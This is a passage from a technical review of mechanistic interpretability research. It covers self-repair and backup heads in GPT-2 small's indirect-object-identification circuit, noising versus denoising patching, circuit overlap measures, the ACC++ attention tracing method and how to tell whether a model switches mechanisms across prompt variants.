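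The loss of 0.28, or 11%, is about twice the 5% that Wang and colleagues reported. The two experiments differ in at least two ways. Gong and colleagues used zero ablation, which removes the constant part of a head's output, while Wang and colleagues used mean ablation, which keeps it. Gong and colleagues also used a single sentence template, on which the intact model averaged 2.57 instead of 3.56. When they repeated the ablation in another experiment, the loss was 0.23, or 9%, so the figure varies even within their paper. Nobody has separated the effect of the ablation method from that of the sentences.

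To test whether the backups' response matters, they removed the name movers and froze the eight backups at their intact outputs. The logit difference fell by a further 0.57, to about 1.72. This is strong evidence that the response supports the answer in the damaged model. But the drop is only about half of the 1.11 by which the backups' direct contribution had risen. One possible reason is that the final normalisation, which was not frozen, had scaled up their contribution. Later components may also have responded to the freezing.

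Freezing the method's own top eight heads caused a loss of 0.90. Freezing the heads ranked highest by the best gradient-based estimate caused a larger loss, 1.36, although none of them was a documented backup. A negative name mover frozen at its intact output would keep suppressing the right name, so a large loss in this test doesn't show that a head is a backup.

Rescaling by the final normalisation can't explain the ranking. Holding the scale of every normalisation step at its intact value raised the AUC from 0.941 to 0.983. The backups kept about 80% of their score, while the average score of the other heads fell below zero.

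### Interactions in ordinary patching

Heads also interact when nobody has removed a primary set. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, compare two ways of patching a head. Noising runs the model on the original prompt and gives the head its value from a second prompt. Denoising runs the model on the second prompt and gives the head its original value. If the head's contribution simply added to everything else, the two would give the same result. They define the difference as the interaction:

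noising effect = denoising effect + interaction

For name mover 9.9, with second prompts that contain three unrelated names, this difference is 2.575 − 2.281 = 0.294. The head ranks first of 144 by denoising and twelfth by noising. Self-repair is a likely reason. When 9.9 loses the right name in an otherwise intact run, other heads compensate, but in the run on the second prompt no other head supplies that name.

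Noising measures the net loss after the rest of the model has adjusted, while denoising measures what the head adds to a run on a different sentence. "Mary" may not appear in that sentence at all, in which case the copy-suppressing heads would have nothing to attend to. Neither number is therefore the head's contribution to the unaltered run.

Using denoising to avoid self-repair can hide the effects of some components. The heads that detect the repeated name had almost no effect in denoising, because the second prompts contain no repeated name to detect.

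The size of the interaction depends on the second prompt. In GPT-2 small, the head rankings from noising and denoising had a rank correlation of 0.919 when the second prompt only swapped the two names, but 0.509 when it used unrelated names. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove a limit on the interaction that depends on how far the patched head's output moves between the two prompts, how far the rest of the signal moves, and how curved the later computation is. A researcher comparing two contexts could therefore create a difference between them by choosing a second prompt that is close to the original in one context and far from it in the other.

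They also patched the name movers as a group and measured each backup's effect again. The results cast doubt on some of the labels. The effects of heads 9.0, 10.1 and 10.10, three of the four backups that resemble name movers, changed by at most 0.02, so these heads look more like minor name movers that are always active. The effect of head 10.2 rose from 0.05 to 0.31, and head 11.2 went from lowering the logit difference by 0.36 to raising it by 0.24.

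Head 11.2 shows why a score for finding backups should account for the direction of a head's effect as well as its size. The head lowers the logit difference before the removal and raises it afterward, as a backup should, but the second effect is smaller than the first. A score based only on the change in size would therefore rank it below an irrelevant head. Conditional co-ablation measures effects over the whole vocabulary and uses a different replacement value, so it may rank head 11.2 higher than this suggests.

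The effect of patching a whole group of heads can also change sign. Patching the 118 heads outside the IOI circuit lowered the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit was intact and raised it by 1.08 when the circuit was gone. A researcher who tested these heads only in the damaged model would conclude that they reduce the model's preference for the right answer.

### AND, OR and ADDER gates

Chen and colleagues compare the OR gate with two others. An AND gate needs all its inputs, while an ADDER gate sums them, so each contributes separately. Noising one input at a time misses at least part of an OR gate but finds every input of an AND gate, because losing any one of them breaks the gate. Denoising does the reverse, and both methods find ADDER gates.

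They therefore ran two circuit searches on the IOI task in GPT-2 small, one with noising and one with denoising. They labelled a connection AND if only noising found it, OR if only denoising found it, and ADDER if both did. Then they removed one or two connections into the same component. For AND gates, removing two changed the output about as much as removing one. For OR gates, removing one made little difference, and for ADDER gates, removing two had a much larger effect than removing one. The labels are reliable only if the two searches keep similar numbers of connections. Otherwise, the larger set includes ADDER connections that the smaller one misses, and these are mislabelled as AND or OR.

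The OR gates almost always joined heads with the same function, while the AND gates typically joined heads with different functions. This fits the idea that heads with the same function can replace one another.

However, we cannot tell from an OR label which input the intact model relied on. The label applies both to a model in which two heads supply the answer and either alone would be enough, and to context 2 of Model R, where only A supplies it.

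### Other mechanisms and models

Outside the IOI task, no documented backups exist to recover, so Gong and colleagues measured repair directly. They removed a primary set, froze one other head at its intact output and recorded the further loss in performance. The larger the loss, the more of the repair that head had been doing. They then ranked heads by this loss and compared the ranking with the one from conditional co-ablation, using separate prompts for each.

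The rankings agreed only weakly, with a mean rank correlation of +0.123 (1 would be perfect agreement) over four types of primary set and three prompt forms for each. The correlation was positive in 11 of the 12 cases, so the relationship is probably real. It averaged 0.204 for name movers, 0.193 for induction heads, 0.066 for S-inhibition heads and 0.030 for duplicate token heads. Even for the name movers, the score is a poor guide to how much repair each head does. The AUC can be high despite this low correlation because it depends on only eight heads, while the correlation depends on the order of all of them.

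The test on eight other models, from Pythia-160M to Llama-3.1-8B, used inputs in which a random sequence of tokens appears twice. Induction heads let a model predict the second copy by looking back at the first. The researchers took the top four induction heads as the primary set. They removed these four along with the ten heads that the method ranked highest, and compared this with removing the same four along with ten random heads. Removal did more damage with the method's ten heads than with the random ten in all eight models, 1.9 times as much in Pythia-160M and 22.5 times as much in Qwen2.5-7B.

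This is weak evidence that the method finds backups. The damage includes the loss of whatever the ten heads were already doing in the intact model, so a head that was always important would count as a success. Removing the next ten induction heads instead did more damage in three of the eight models. The gradient-based estimate that reached only 0.665 on the IOI task did slightly better here on average, with a factor of 6.86 against 6.70.

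### A search that found no replacement

Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026), in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, removed a whole circuit and looked for another. Their task depends on whether the next noun should be a person or a thing. "The bridge was inspected by the" should continue with a word like "engineer", and "The bridge was flooded by the" with one like "storm". In GPT-2 small and three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters, they found circuits that restored at least 85% of the difference between such prompts.

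Ablating the 20 most important connections left less than 6% of the difference in every model, whereas ablating any other set of 20 that the researchers tried left at least 58%. They then removed the full circuit and ran the same search on what remained. The best circuit they found restored at most 0.04% of the difference. When they removed only the top 20 connections, the best replacement restored between 2% and 6%.

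Self-repair like that seen in the IOI task doesn't seem to restore every behaviour. Punzo and colleagues acknowledge that a backup could still exist but be spread over many connections or require a different search to find.

The removal was also more drastic than knocking out three name movers. The connection from the input to the first MLP layer was among the most important, and the meaning of the verb seems to enter the circuit there. Cutting that connection would leave a later backup with no information to use. Removing the duplicate token and induction heads from the IOI circuit might similarly make its backup name movers look useless. The experiment is therefore good evidence against a second, independent route, but weaker evidence against backups for a single step. Removing only the later MLP layers that write the final preference would match the IOI knockout more closely.

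### Using the method to test a claimed switch

Suppose a researcher has ablated head A in two contexts, found damage only in the first, and suspects that the model switches to head B in the second. They could run conditional co-ablation in each context with A as the primary set. Applied to Models R and S, with the loss in output in place of E, it gives:

| | R, context 1 | R, context 2 | S, context 1 | S, context 2 |
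|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss from ablating B, A present | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Loss from ablating B, A removed | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Growth | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

B's growth in context 2 of Model R correctly indicates that ablating A caused only a small loss because of a backup. In Model S, where the switch is real, nothing grows. A difference in growth between the contexts is therefore not evidence of a switch, and in this example it is evidence of a backup.

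Finding no growth is harder to interpret, because it happens both in context 2 of Model S and when two backups can each replace A completely. After A is removed, ablating either backup alone does no damage because the other takes over, so neither scores above zero. The researcher would have to remove both along with A to detect them, which brings back the problem of searching over sets.

Scores from different contexts are not directly comparable, because E depends on how confident the intact model is. Suppose only two answers are plausible, with probabilities p and 1 − p, and ablating a head changes the gap between their logits by g. Then E = p(1 − p)g². The same g gives a score of 0.25g² when the two answers are equally likely and 0.09g² when one has a probability of 0.9. A head could therefore appear to be a stronger backup in one context merely because the model is less confident there.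 Comparing changes in the logit difference would avoid this, but it requires knowing the right answer.

The result also depends on which heads are in the primary set. Adding one unrelated head to the three name movers lowered the AUC to 0.92, and adding four lowered it to 0.74. If a model does switch mechanisms, some of the heads in the primary set for context 1 will not belong in the set for context 2, so the researcher should repeat the test with each context's own set.

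Gong and colleagues varied the wording of the IOI task. When sentences began with "After … arrived at" or "While … were at" instead of "When … went to", the AUC was 0.93 and 0.92 respectively, close to the original 0.94. The documented backups therefore still tend to gain importance after the name movers are removed, even when the wording changes. But the ranking depends on what happens without the name movers, and a head can have the same score in two contexts without supplying the answer in either. The similar AUCs don't establish that the name movers supply the answer equally in all three wordings when nothing has been removed.

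## Prompts that repeat both names: a mechanism produced by the knockout

The algorithm that Wang and colleagues attributed to GPT-2 small drops repeated names, so it works only if one name is left. In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) tested the model on prompts that repeat both names, leaving none. They wanted to know whether the model handles these prompts by reusing the IOI circuit, by using the same heads differently, or by switching to other heads.

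### Prompts on which the algorithm should fail

A DoubleIO prompt mentions the indirect object a second time, so the running example might become "Mary and John went to the store. Mary had a good day. John gave a drink to". The answer is still "Mary", but both names now occur twice, so dropping repeated names leaves no name to choose. A TripleIO prompt mentions "Mary" a third time, for example by adding "Mary was enjoying the situation." Dropping repeated names fails here too, and dropping the more frequent name would leave "John", the wrong answer.

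Wang and colleagues had tried much the same thing in 2022 to see whether knowing the circuit would help them write prompts that the model gets wrong. When they added an unrelated sentence about Mary, the right answer, to ordinary IOI prompts, the logit difference fell from 3.55 to 1.23, and the model ranked the wrong name above the right one 23.4% of the time instead of 0.7%. When the added sentence was about John, the wrong answer, the logit difference rose slightly, to 3.64, and the model ranked the wrong name above the right one only 0.4% of the time.

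The model still ranked the right name higher on more than three quarters of the adversarial prompts. Both names are repeated in these prompts, so repetition alone can't identify the right one, and the model must distinguish them some other way.

### A circuit that outperforms its model

Nainani and colleagues ran the full model and the 2022 circuit on 200 prompts of each kind. To test the circuit, they knocked out everything outside it.

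| Prompts | Logit difference, full model | Logit difference, circuit | Circuit as a share of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base IOI | 3.484 | 3.119 | 90% |
| DoubleIO | 2.118 | 2.722 | 129% |
| TripleIO | 1.227 | 3.174 | 259% |

Each extra "Mary" weakens the full model's preference for the right name, but the circuit does as well on TripleIO as on the base prompts. Someone who looked only at the circuit would conclude that the extra names make almost no difference.

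A circuit should account for what the model does, including how poorly it performs. On TripleIO, the 2022 circuit leaves out whatever lowers the model's performance by almost two logits. By Wang and colleagues' own criterion, the absolute gap between circuit and model, it becomes less faithful with each added name (gaps of 0.37, 0.60 and 1.95). Many later papers instead divide the circuit's performance by the model's, usually after subtracting a baseline from both. A score of 1 then means a match, but a higher score is easy to mistake for an even better result.

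Researchers sometimes treat it as a strength when a circuit outperforms the full model. *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (2024) does this with circuits that can outperform GPT-2 using far fewer heads. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) studies garden-path sentences, whose beginnings suggest the wrong reading, and reports a circuit score of 3.48 for one type and 0.20 for another. Neither circuit reproduces the model's behaviour, although only the score of 0.20 looks like a failure.

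The problem also arises on ordinary prompts, where it is harder to notice. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether circuits make the same mistakes as their models. GPT-2 small chose the wrong name on 884 of 100,000 ordinary IOI prompts. With the rest of the model mean-ablated, the 2022 circuit scored 0.956 and agreed with the model on 99.5% of the prompts that the model got right, but it repeated only 15.2% of the model's errors. Since errors make up less than 1% of the prompts, they barely affect the average. Two circuits found by automated methods scored above 1 (1.167 and 1.486) but repeated only 11% to 12% of the errors.

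### How the knockout redirects the circuit

Nainani and colleagues traced the circuit's unexpected success to how they had tested it. They call the effect S2 hacking because S2 is the usual label for the second occurrence of the subject, here the second "John".

Each head belongs to the circuit only at a particular word, such as the second "John" for the duplicate token heads, so the circuit covers 1.1% of the model's pairs of head and word position. Testing the circuit means replacing the outputs of all the other pairs with averages, including the same heads' outputs at other words. On a base prompt, this removes little useful information because "John" is the only name that repeats, but on a DoubleIO prompt it also removes the signal that "Mary" has repeated.

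The effect starts with duplicate token head 3.0. In the full model, this head can detect a repetition at both the second "Mary" and the second "John". The circuit keeps only its output at the second "John". The same is true of induction heads 5.5 and 5.9, which come next.

S-inhibition head 8.6 then reads these signals from the last word. In the full model, it divides its attention between the two repeated names, but in the circuit it attends mostly to the second "John", where the repetition signal remains. The name movers therefore receive a strong signal to avoid "John" but little signal to avoid "Mary", so they copy "Mary".

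In a 2022 experiment, Wang and colleagues found that some of the earlier heads, including 5.9, affect where the S-inhibition heads attend as well as what they read there. Removing the earlier heads' output at the second "Mary" should therefore make the S-inhibition heads less likely to attend to that word, which helps to explain why 8.6 attends elsewhere after the knockout.

Dividing attention between the two names can cancel a head's effect, because the two signals oppose each other. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that each unit of attention on the second "John" adds 2 to the logit difference and each unit on the second "Mary" subtracts 2. If head 8.6 puts 0.4 of its attention on each, its net effect is zero. If the knockout moves all of that attention to "John", the effect becomes 0.8 × 2 = 1.6. The head follows the same rule in both runs, and its effect changes because the knockout removes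 one of the two signals.

Two other S-inhibition heads, 7.3 and 7.9, favour the second "John" in the full model too, which is probably partly why the intact model still tends to choose "Mary". So S2 hacking exaggerates a preference the model already has. The knockout produces the nearly complete protection from the repeated "Mary" that the intact model lacks. Wang and colleagues also noticed, but did not investigate, that the S-inhibition heads attend to the second "Mary" on their adversarial prompts.

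Zhang and colleagues found that missing inputs to the S-inhibition heads also account for many of the model's errors that the circuit fails to reproduce on ordinary prompts. They searched for omitted heads to restore and added 63 pairs of head and position to the circuit. On 26,000 new prompts, the model made 225 errors. The enlarged circuit reproduced 75.1% of them, compared with 14.2% for the original. Agreement on the prompts that the model got right fell only from 99.3% to 98.9%. Shifting the original circuit's output toward the subject's name, by enough to lose the same amount of agreement, reproduced 20.4% of the errors.

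They then examined the enlarged circuit's 137 new errors. They reproduced 120 of them by feeding the original circuit's name-moving heads only the changed signal that the S-inhibition heads read from the second "John". Part of that signal comes from the object in the sentence. When the researchers replaced the information from the object's position with what "snack" would have supplied, the circuit again favored the correct name on 107 of the 137 prompts. Holding the S-inhibition heads at their earlier outputs undid 68 of those 107 corrections.

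These experiments were run on a circuit with most of the model ablated, so they don't prove that the intact model makes its mistakes this way. But they do show that the original circuit's S-inhibition heads work with unusually clean inputs, even on the prompts the circuit was designed for.

### Why this isn't self-repair

S2 hacking resembles self-repair in that a later head changes its output when earlier heads are removed. But self-repair offsets the loss of something that supported the answer, whereas the knockout on a DoubleIO prompt removes a signal that opposed it. Head 8.6 doesn't take over another head's function, and the circuit ends up with a larger logit difference than the intact model.

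Freezing should have opposite effects in the two cases. When Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and froze the backup heads at their intact outputs, the logit difference moved further from the intact model's. If S2 hacking explains the DoubleIO result, inserting head 8.6's output from the full model into the circuit should make the circuit a better description of the model, even though the circuit's logit difference would fall.

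Self-repair distorts the measured importance of a removed component, whereas redirection distorts the apparent behaviour of the components that remain. Redirection is therefore a particular danger when researchers isolate a circuit and treat its success as evidence of how the full model works. If Nainani and colleagues had not compared the circuit with the full model, they could have credited GPT-2 small with a robust method for handling repeated names.

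### Searching again on the new prompts

Nainani and colleagues then searched for a circuit on each new prompt type from scratch, and both times found the same 26 heads as in the base circuit. The base circuit has 110 edges (connections between components), the DoubleIO circuit has 120 and the TripleIO circuit has 130. The edge overlap with the base circuit is 92% for DoubleIO and 85% for TripleIO, as expected if each keeps all 110 edges and adds 10 or 20. The added edges supply extra inputs to heads that were already in the base circuit.

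This is good evidence against the simplest kind of switch, in which one set of heads replaces another. Two random sets of 26 heads out of 144 would share fewer than five on average. The rediscovered circuits also no longer outperform the model. Their logit differences are 1.621 on DoubleIO and 0.974 on TripleIO, both a little under 80% of the model's.

All three circuits contain the same 26 heads, but eight of these are backup name movers. Finding those eight in every circuit doesn't establish that the intact model relies on them for any of the prompts.

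An edge overlap of 85% is also weaker evidence of a shared mechanism than it sounds. On TripleIO, the original and rediscovered circuits contain the same heads, but the original has a logit difference of 3.174 and the rediscovered one 0.974. The few edges that differ therefore account for a gap of 2.2 logits, which is larger than the full model's logit difference.

Other studies confirm that overlap is a poor guide to function. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) finds that no overlap and full overlap predict whether a circuit for one task will work on another, but moderate overlap predicts little. When Rai and colleagues tested circuits on variants of the same task, the median edge overlap was 0.54 for pairs that transferred in both directions, 0.55 for pairs that transferred in only one, and 0.45 for pairs that didn't transfer. Of their 21 pairs of IOI variants, which included sentences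 with three people instead of two, 3 transferred both ways, 14 one way and 4 neither. None of the 7 pairs in GPT-2 small transferred both ways.

We also need to know how much overlap to expect when nothing has changed. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) measures this for models that grade text. In one case, rewording the instruction left 74.9% of the edges in common, which is more than the 65% to 70% shared by circuits from two halves of the same data. Random circuits shared less than 5%. For GPT-2 small, repeating the search on fresh base prompts would show whether 85% is low. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reports that even a change of ordinary template can lead to a different IOI circuit.

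### Whether the model switched

The same list of heads can contain more than one mechanism. Rai and colleagues showed this by mixing arithmetic problems with questions about which object was in which box, then searching for a single circuit. That circuit scored 0.92 on arithmetic and 0.70 on the boxes, while circuits found on one task alone scored −0.17 and 0.12 on the other. Of the mixed circuit's edges, 28% belonged to both single-task circuits, 15% only to the arithmetic circuit and 55% only to the box circuit. A researcher who saw only the mixed circuit would have no reason to suspect two mechanisms. *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026) adds that a model can use its usual arithmetic circuit on a new format and still get the answer wrong.

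Some of the shared heads in GPT-2 small behave differently on the new prompts, most clearly head 8.6, but this doesn't have to be a mechanism switch. A head that attends to any name marked as repeated will attend to one place in a base prompt and two in a DoubleIO prompt, even though its computation is the same. This seems the most natural explanation for 8.6.

The search may also have missed some heads. Path patching prevents later heads from compensating, but it can still overlook the inputs to an OR gate. If two heads outside the circuit both indicated on DoubleIO prompts that John is giving the drink, and either alone was enough, the search would leave out both. The rediscovered circuits fall more than 20% short of the model, so such heads could exist.

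One way to look for a second, independent route would be to remove the rediscovered circuit and see whether the rest of the model still prefers "Mary". Chen and colleagues report that several researchers already test completeness this way, because trying too few sets of knockouts gives unreliable results. If the preference disappeared, such a route would be unlikely, but if the preference remained, it might come from a route that the model uses only after the removal.

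The preference of heads 7.3 and 7.9 for the second "John" is a better lead because it appears in the intact model. The heads may favour the most recent repeated name, or the name of the person doing the giving. On a base prompt, both rules pick "John", as does a rule that picks the only repeated name. The model may have been using one of the first two rules all along, in which case the DoubleIO prompts show that the algorithm was misdescribed, not that the mechanism changed. Recording where the two heads attend in intact runs, while varying which name comes last and who does the giving, would help separate these possibilities without ablation.

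## The same task in differently worded prompts: circuits traced without ablation

Franco, Tassis and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Highly Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, compared circuits across many wordings of the IOI task. They traced a separate circuit for every prompt that GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2 2B answered correctly, by recording what heads did in one intact run of the model per prompt. They conclude that none of the three models has a single IOI circuit.

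### How ACC++ traces a circuit

Their method, ACC++, explains why a head attends where it does. A head computes a score for each word it could attend to, then converts the scores into weights that add up to 1. Leaving constants aside, the score is:

score(d, s) = x_d · Ω x_s

Here x_d is the residual stream at the position the head writes to, x_s is the stream at a position it could attend to, and Ω is a matrix fixed by the head's weights. Singular value decomposition splits Ω into a sum of channels, 64 per head in GPT-2 small. Each channel computes one number from each of the two positions and multiplies them. Because the stream is a sum of earlier components' outputs, the score splits into one term for each earlier component and channel. Franco and colleagues use the term "signal" for what one component writes into one channel.

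ACC++ ranks the signals by how much they contribute to the attention weight on a given word, allowing for competition from the other words. It then subtracts them from the sum one at a time, largest first, recalculating the weight after each subtraction. It stops when the weight falls below 2.5 divided by the number of words the head could attend to. The subtracted signals become connections in the circuit.

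The trace starts from components that directly affect the answer's logit and works backwards. If name mover 9.9 attends to "Mary" partly because of a signal from head 8.6, the next step is to find out why 8.6 attends where it does. The trace ends at MLPs, which have no attention to explain. It covers only where heads attend, so it could miss a change in what a head copies from there.

The subtraction affects only the calculation of one head's attention. No later component runs on the altered sum, so the tracing can't trigger a backup component. Ablating A gave the same result in the constructed models R and S, but this kind of trace would distinguish them in context 2 because it starts from what each head contributes to the unaltered run.

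Franco and colleagues also tested the signals by removing or strengthening them in a running model. This changed performance on the IOI task much more than doing the same with random signals. Self-repair could affect the size of those changes, but not the circuits, which the researchers had already traced.

### How far the circuits differ

The prompts use 15 wordings, such as "Then, … had a long argument" and "While … were commuting to the station". Each wording has an ABBA version, which names the right answer first ("Mary and John … John gave"), and a BABA version, which names it second ("John and Mary … John gave"). There are 100 examples of each combination, for a total of 3,000 prompts.

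Franco and colleagues compared circuits using the Jaccard distance, which is the fraction of all the elements in two circuits that appear in only one of them. It is 0 for identical circuits and 1 for circuits with nothing in common. They tried three kinds of element: components, connections, and connections with their channels. Prompts formed the clearest groups when the elements were connections with their channels, and the least clear when they were components. The model can therefore use much the same heads on two prompts while the signals between those heads differ.

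They report that GPT-2 small's circuits divide mainly by name order and Pythia-160M's by wording, while Gemma-2 2B's follow neither closely. The table gives average distances within each group of prompts, relative to the average over all prompts:

| Prompts compared | GPT-2 small | Pythia-160M | Gemma-2 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Same name order | 0.96–0.98 | 0.98–0.99 | 0.98–1.00 |
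| Same wording, range | 0.85–0.99 | 0.78–0.92 | 0.94–0.99 |
| Same wording, average | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.97 |

These differences are small. In GPT-2 small, the circuits for two prompts with the same name order are about 97% as far apart as those for two prompts drawn from the whole set. The families reflect real tendencies, but most of the variation is within them, between prompts that no one would expect to need different mechanisms.

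The figures also give little reason to think that name order matters more than wording in GPT-2 small. About half of all pairs share a name order, so an average of 0.97 for those pairs implies an average of about 1.03 for the rest, a gap of 0.06. The same calculation for wording gives a gap of about 0.07.

### One difference in detail

Franco and colleagues described each family by the circuit with the smallest average distance to the others. In GPT-2 small, the two name orders differ most clearly in what name mover 9.9 reads.

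The BABA prompt is "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to". Four earlier heads mark "Kelly" as the second item in a pair. Head 8.6 writes a matching signal at "to", and the match leads 9.9 to attend to "Kelly". The ABBA prompt is "While Justin and Daniel were working at the house, Daniel gave a snack to". Because the answer comes first, the model can't identify it as the second item, and heads 0.9, 0.11 and 1.9 instead mark "Justin" with more general signals about sentence structure. Head 8.6 writes a signal about words that mirror an earlier element.

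A language model wrote these descriptions after reading passages where each signal was strong. Many of the passages behind the "second item" label are program code, with "a2" following "a1". In another test, a model used the descriptions to tell passages where a signal was strong from random ones. For the median GPT-2 small signal, it was right 70% of the time, against 50% for guessing. The labels are therefore hypotheses about what the signals mean.

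Comparing the signals directly doesn't depend on the labels. The signals that 9.9 reads at "to" in the two circuits have negative cosine similarity, so they point in partly opposite directions. The two prompts differ in wording as well as name order, so we can't attribute all of this difference to name order.

The opposite directions may not mean different mechanisms either. Head 8.6 is an S-inhibition head, and these heads signal where the first "John" stands. That position differs between ABBA and BABA prompts, so under a single rule, "attend to the name that isn't in the marked position", 9.9 would receive opposite signals in the two orders. The 2022 patching results fit such a rule. By Wang and colleagues' formula, reversing only the position signal changes the logit difference from 3.30 to −1.32, so the name movers still respond to the signal and mostly favour the other name. A single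 rule explains the contrast at "to", but not why different heads mark the answer in the two circuits.

A difference in Pythia-160M is easier to interpret. The wording "were commuting to the station" contains a "to" before the final one, and head 4.5 attends from the second "to" to the first. The wording "were working at the store" has only the final "to", so that connection is missing. The same head also responds to the repeated name in both wordings. It seems to respond to repetition in both prompts, and the first prompt has more of it. This resembles the case of head 8.6 on the DoubleIO prompts, and neither is a mechanism switch.

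### How a trace can exaggerate a difference

ACC++ stops subtracting signals once the attention weight falls below a threshold, so it can leave out signals that were active. For example, suppose a head can attend to 15 words, which puts the threshold at about 0.17, and gives "Mary" 0.6 of its attention. Signal P adds 2.2 to the score for "Mary" and signal Q adds 2.1. Subtracting P alone lowers the weight to 0.14, so the search stops and lists only P. If another prompt has the strengths reversed, the search lists only Q. The two circuits would then share no signals on this head, although both signals were active on both prompts at almost the same strength.

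Unlike single ablations, ACC++ would find both inputs to an OR gate, because it keeps subtracting contributors until the attention weight falls below a threshold. It then stops, so it misses any further contributors. Some of the variation within families may come from near-ties between the contributors it finds and those it misses. Lower thresholds produce larger circuits, so repeating the comparison at several thresholds would help to show how much of the variation comes from these near-ties.

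### Many circuits or one mechanism

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested directly whether different circuits perform different computations. They kept the task and the form of the prompt the same and varied only how common the words were. The model sees a sequence such as A B C D, then some other words, then A B C, and should continue with D. The researchers drew the words from one of four frequency bands, or from all four in a control condition. For each condition, they searched for a circuit on three separate sets of data in each of five Pythia models, from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which gave 75 circuits.

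Bayat Makou and colleagues found the circuits with ACDC, an automated search that ablates connections one at a time and discards those whose removal barely changes the output. The circuits differed between bands, and those for rarer words were larger. But connections kept for only one band also helped on the others. In the four larger models, a core of connections common to most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Interchange interventions also indicated that internal representations were interchangeable between bands. The researchers call the mismatch "phantom specialization".

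They attribute this to redundancy. When several connections can each serve the same function, like the inputs to an OR gate, the search keeps only some of them, and a small change in the input can change which ones it keeps. Repeated searches within one frequency band also returned different circuits, so minimal circuits can produce a false switch in practice.

A finding of no difference is convincing only if the test could have detected one, so the researchers trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from memory after another. In six of these models, ablations confirmed that the two rules relied on different groups of components. The original test then found that the two rules' circuits differed in both structure and function.

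The transfer results don't rule out switching, because the researchers tested each circuit on another band by ablating the connections outside the circuit. If a model used route P for rare words and route Q for common ones, but either route could handle both, the two circuits would transfer perfectly even though the intact model had switched. The interchange results make this scenario less likely.

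Transfer tests also need to keep only the connections that the search selected. A more lenient version keeps every outgoing connection from any component that has at least one selected outgoing connection, which raised the circuits' accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. A circuit may therefore transfer under the lenient version because of connections that the search rejected.

Bayat Makou and colleagues point out that Franco and colleagues varied the structure of the prompt but never tested whether one family's circuit works on another's prompts. This is a fair objection to inferring different mechanisms from the clusters, but their own result doesn't settle the IOI case. They compared connections between whole components, with all word positions merged, and say they did not test for specialisation at finer levels. The prompt families are clearest in the channels within those connections.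 Changing the frequency of a word is also a smaller change than moving the answer from first place to second, so the same mechanism could handle the first change but not the second.

### When unrelated tasks share a circuit

Overlap between circuits can mislead in the other direction, since two circuits may share components only because almost every task needs them. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) studied six tasks, including IOI, addition and science questions, in five models. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they selected the 10% of components that an attribution method scored as most important, then kept those that were selected in at least half the examples.

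Zero-ablating a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more, on average, than ablating another task's circuit. With a second attribution method, the gap was 5.4 points. When the circuits consisted of individual MLP neurons, the gaps were 29.4 and 26.8 points.

The whole-component circuits were unspecific mainly because they shared many MLP blocks. In Llama-3.2-3B, 14 of the 17 components that appeared in all six tasks' circuits were MLP blocks. With the first attribution method, circuits for two different tasks had an average Jaccard overlap of 0.56. The two methods' circuits for the same task had an overlap of only 0.23, so changing the method altered the circuit more than changing the task did.

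Some of the gaps may be small simply because both ablations reduce accuracy to nearly zero, which removing several MLP blocks could easily do. The gap would then be close to zero whatever the circuits do. The overlap figures don't depend on the ablations, however, and they provide a useful baseline. If circuits for two wordings of a task overlap no more than circuits for two unrelated tasks, the overlap is not evidence of a shared mechanism.

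Comparing circuits by their neurons doesn't solve the problem. The neurons were specific to tasks, but only about 4% of those in a typical example's circuit belonged to the set that recurred across examples. Finding different neurons for two wordings would therefore be little evidence of a different mechanism, because two examples with the same wording would differ too.

*Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* partly avoids this problem by selecting heads based on their output. Its "lexical task heads" have outputs that describe the task in words, so a head used for every task would not qualify. Instruction and example prompts mostly share these heads, which trigger the later steps that produce the answer.

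Performance still varied a great deal between prompts, in line with how strongly these heads were active. At least some failures occurred because representations of competing tasks diluted the signal. This is a change in the strength of one mechanism rather than a switch to another. The finding covers only how a model represents the task, and the steps from an instruction or a set of examples to that representation could still differ.

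### Differences that would justify speaking of a switch

A component that appears in only one of two circuits could be evidence of a switch, or it may just have fallen below a cutoff in the other. In GPT-2 small, the signals that head 3.2 reads in the BABA circuit closely match those that head 4.7 reads in the ABBA circuit, so the two heads may play the same role in different orders. A researcher could check for a switch by measuring what both heads contribute in unaltered runs of both orders, with no cutoff and otherwise identical wording. If each head contributes substantially in its own order and almost nothing in the other, the model has switched components. If both contribute in both orders, the cutoff created the difference. The measurement should cover what the heads write, since two heads can read the same signal but write different outputs.

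When the same head reads different signals, as 9.9 does, measuring its contribution isn't enough to tell whether the mechanism has switched. An interchange intervention could give 9.9 the signals from the other name order and record where it attends. If it attended to the other name, it would be using the same rule to read both signals, and only the signal's value would have changed. If it stopped attending to either name, the two orders would probably rely on different computations, which could reasonably be called a switch. Self-repair could not distort this measurement, because 9.9's attention depends only on earlier layers, and the heads that might compensate come after it.

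## Retrieving an item from the context: patching that separates three mechanisms

When a model has several ways to reach an answer, an experimenter can patch from a second prompt, chosen so that each way leads to a different word, and see which word the model gives. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) uses this design to study how language models recall which items in a list go together.

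The prompts resemble "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, and Tim loves tea. What does Tim love?" To answer, the model has to record that Tim and tea belong together, which researchers call binding, and then use that record. Earlier studies, some limited to two or three pairs, concluded that models find the answer by its position in the list.

### Three ways to find the answer

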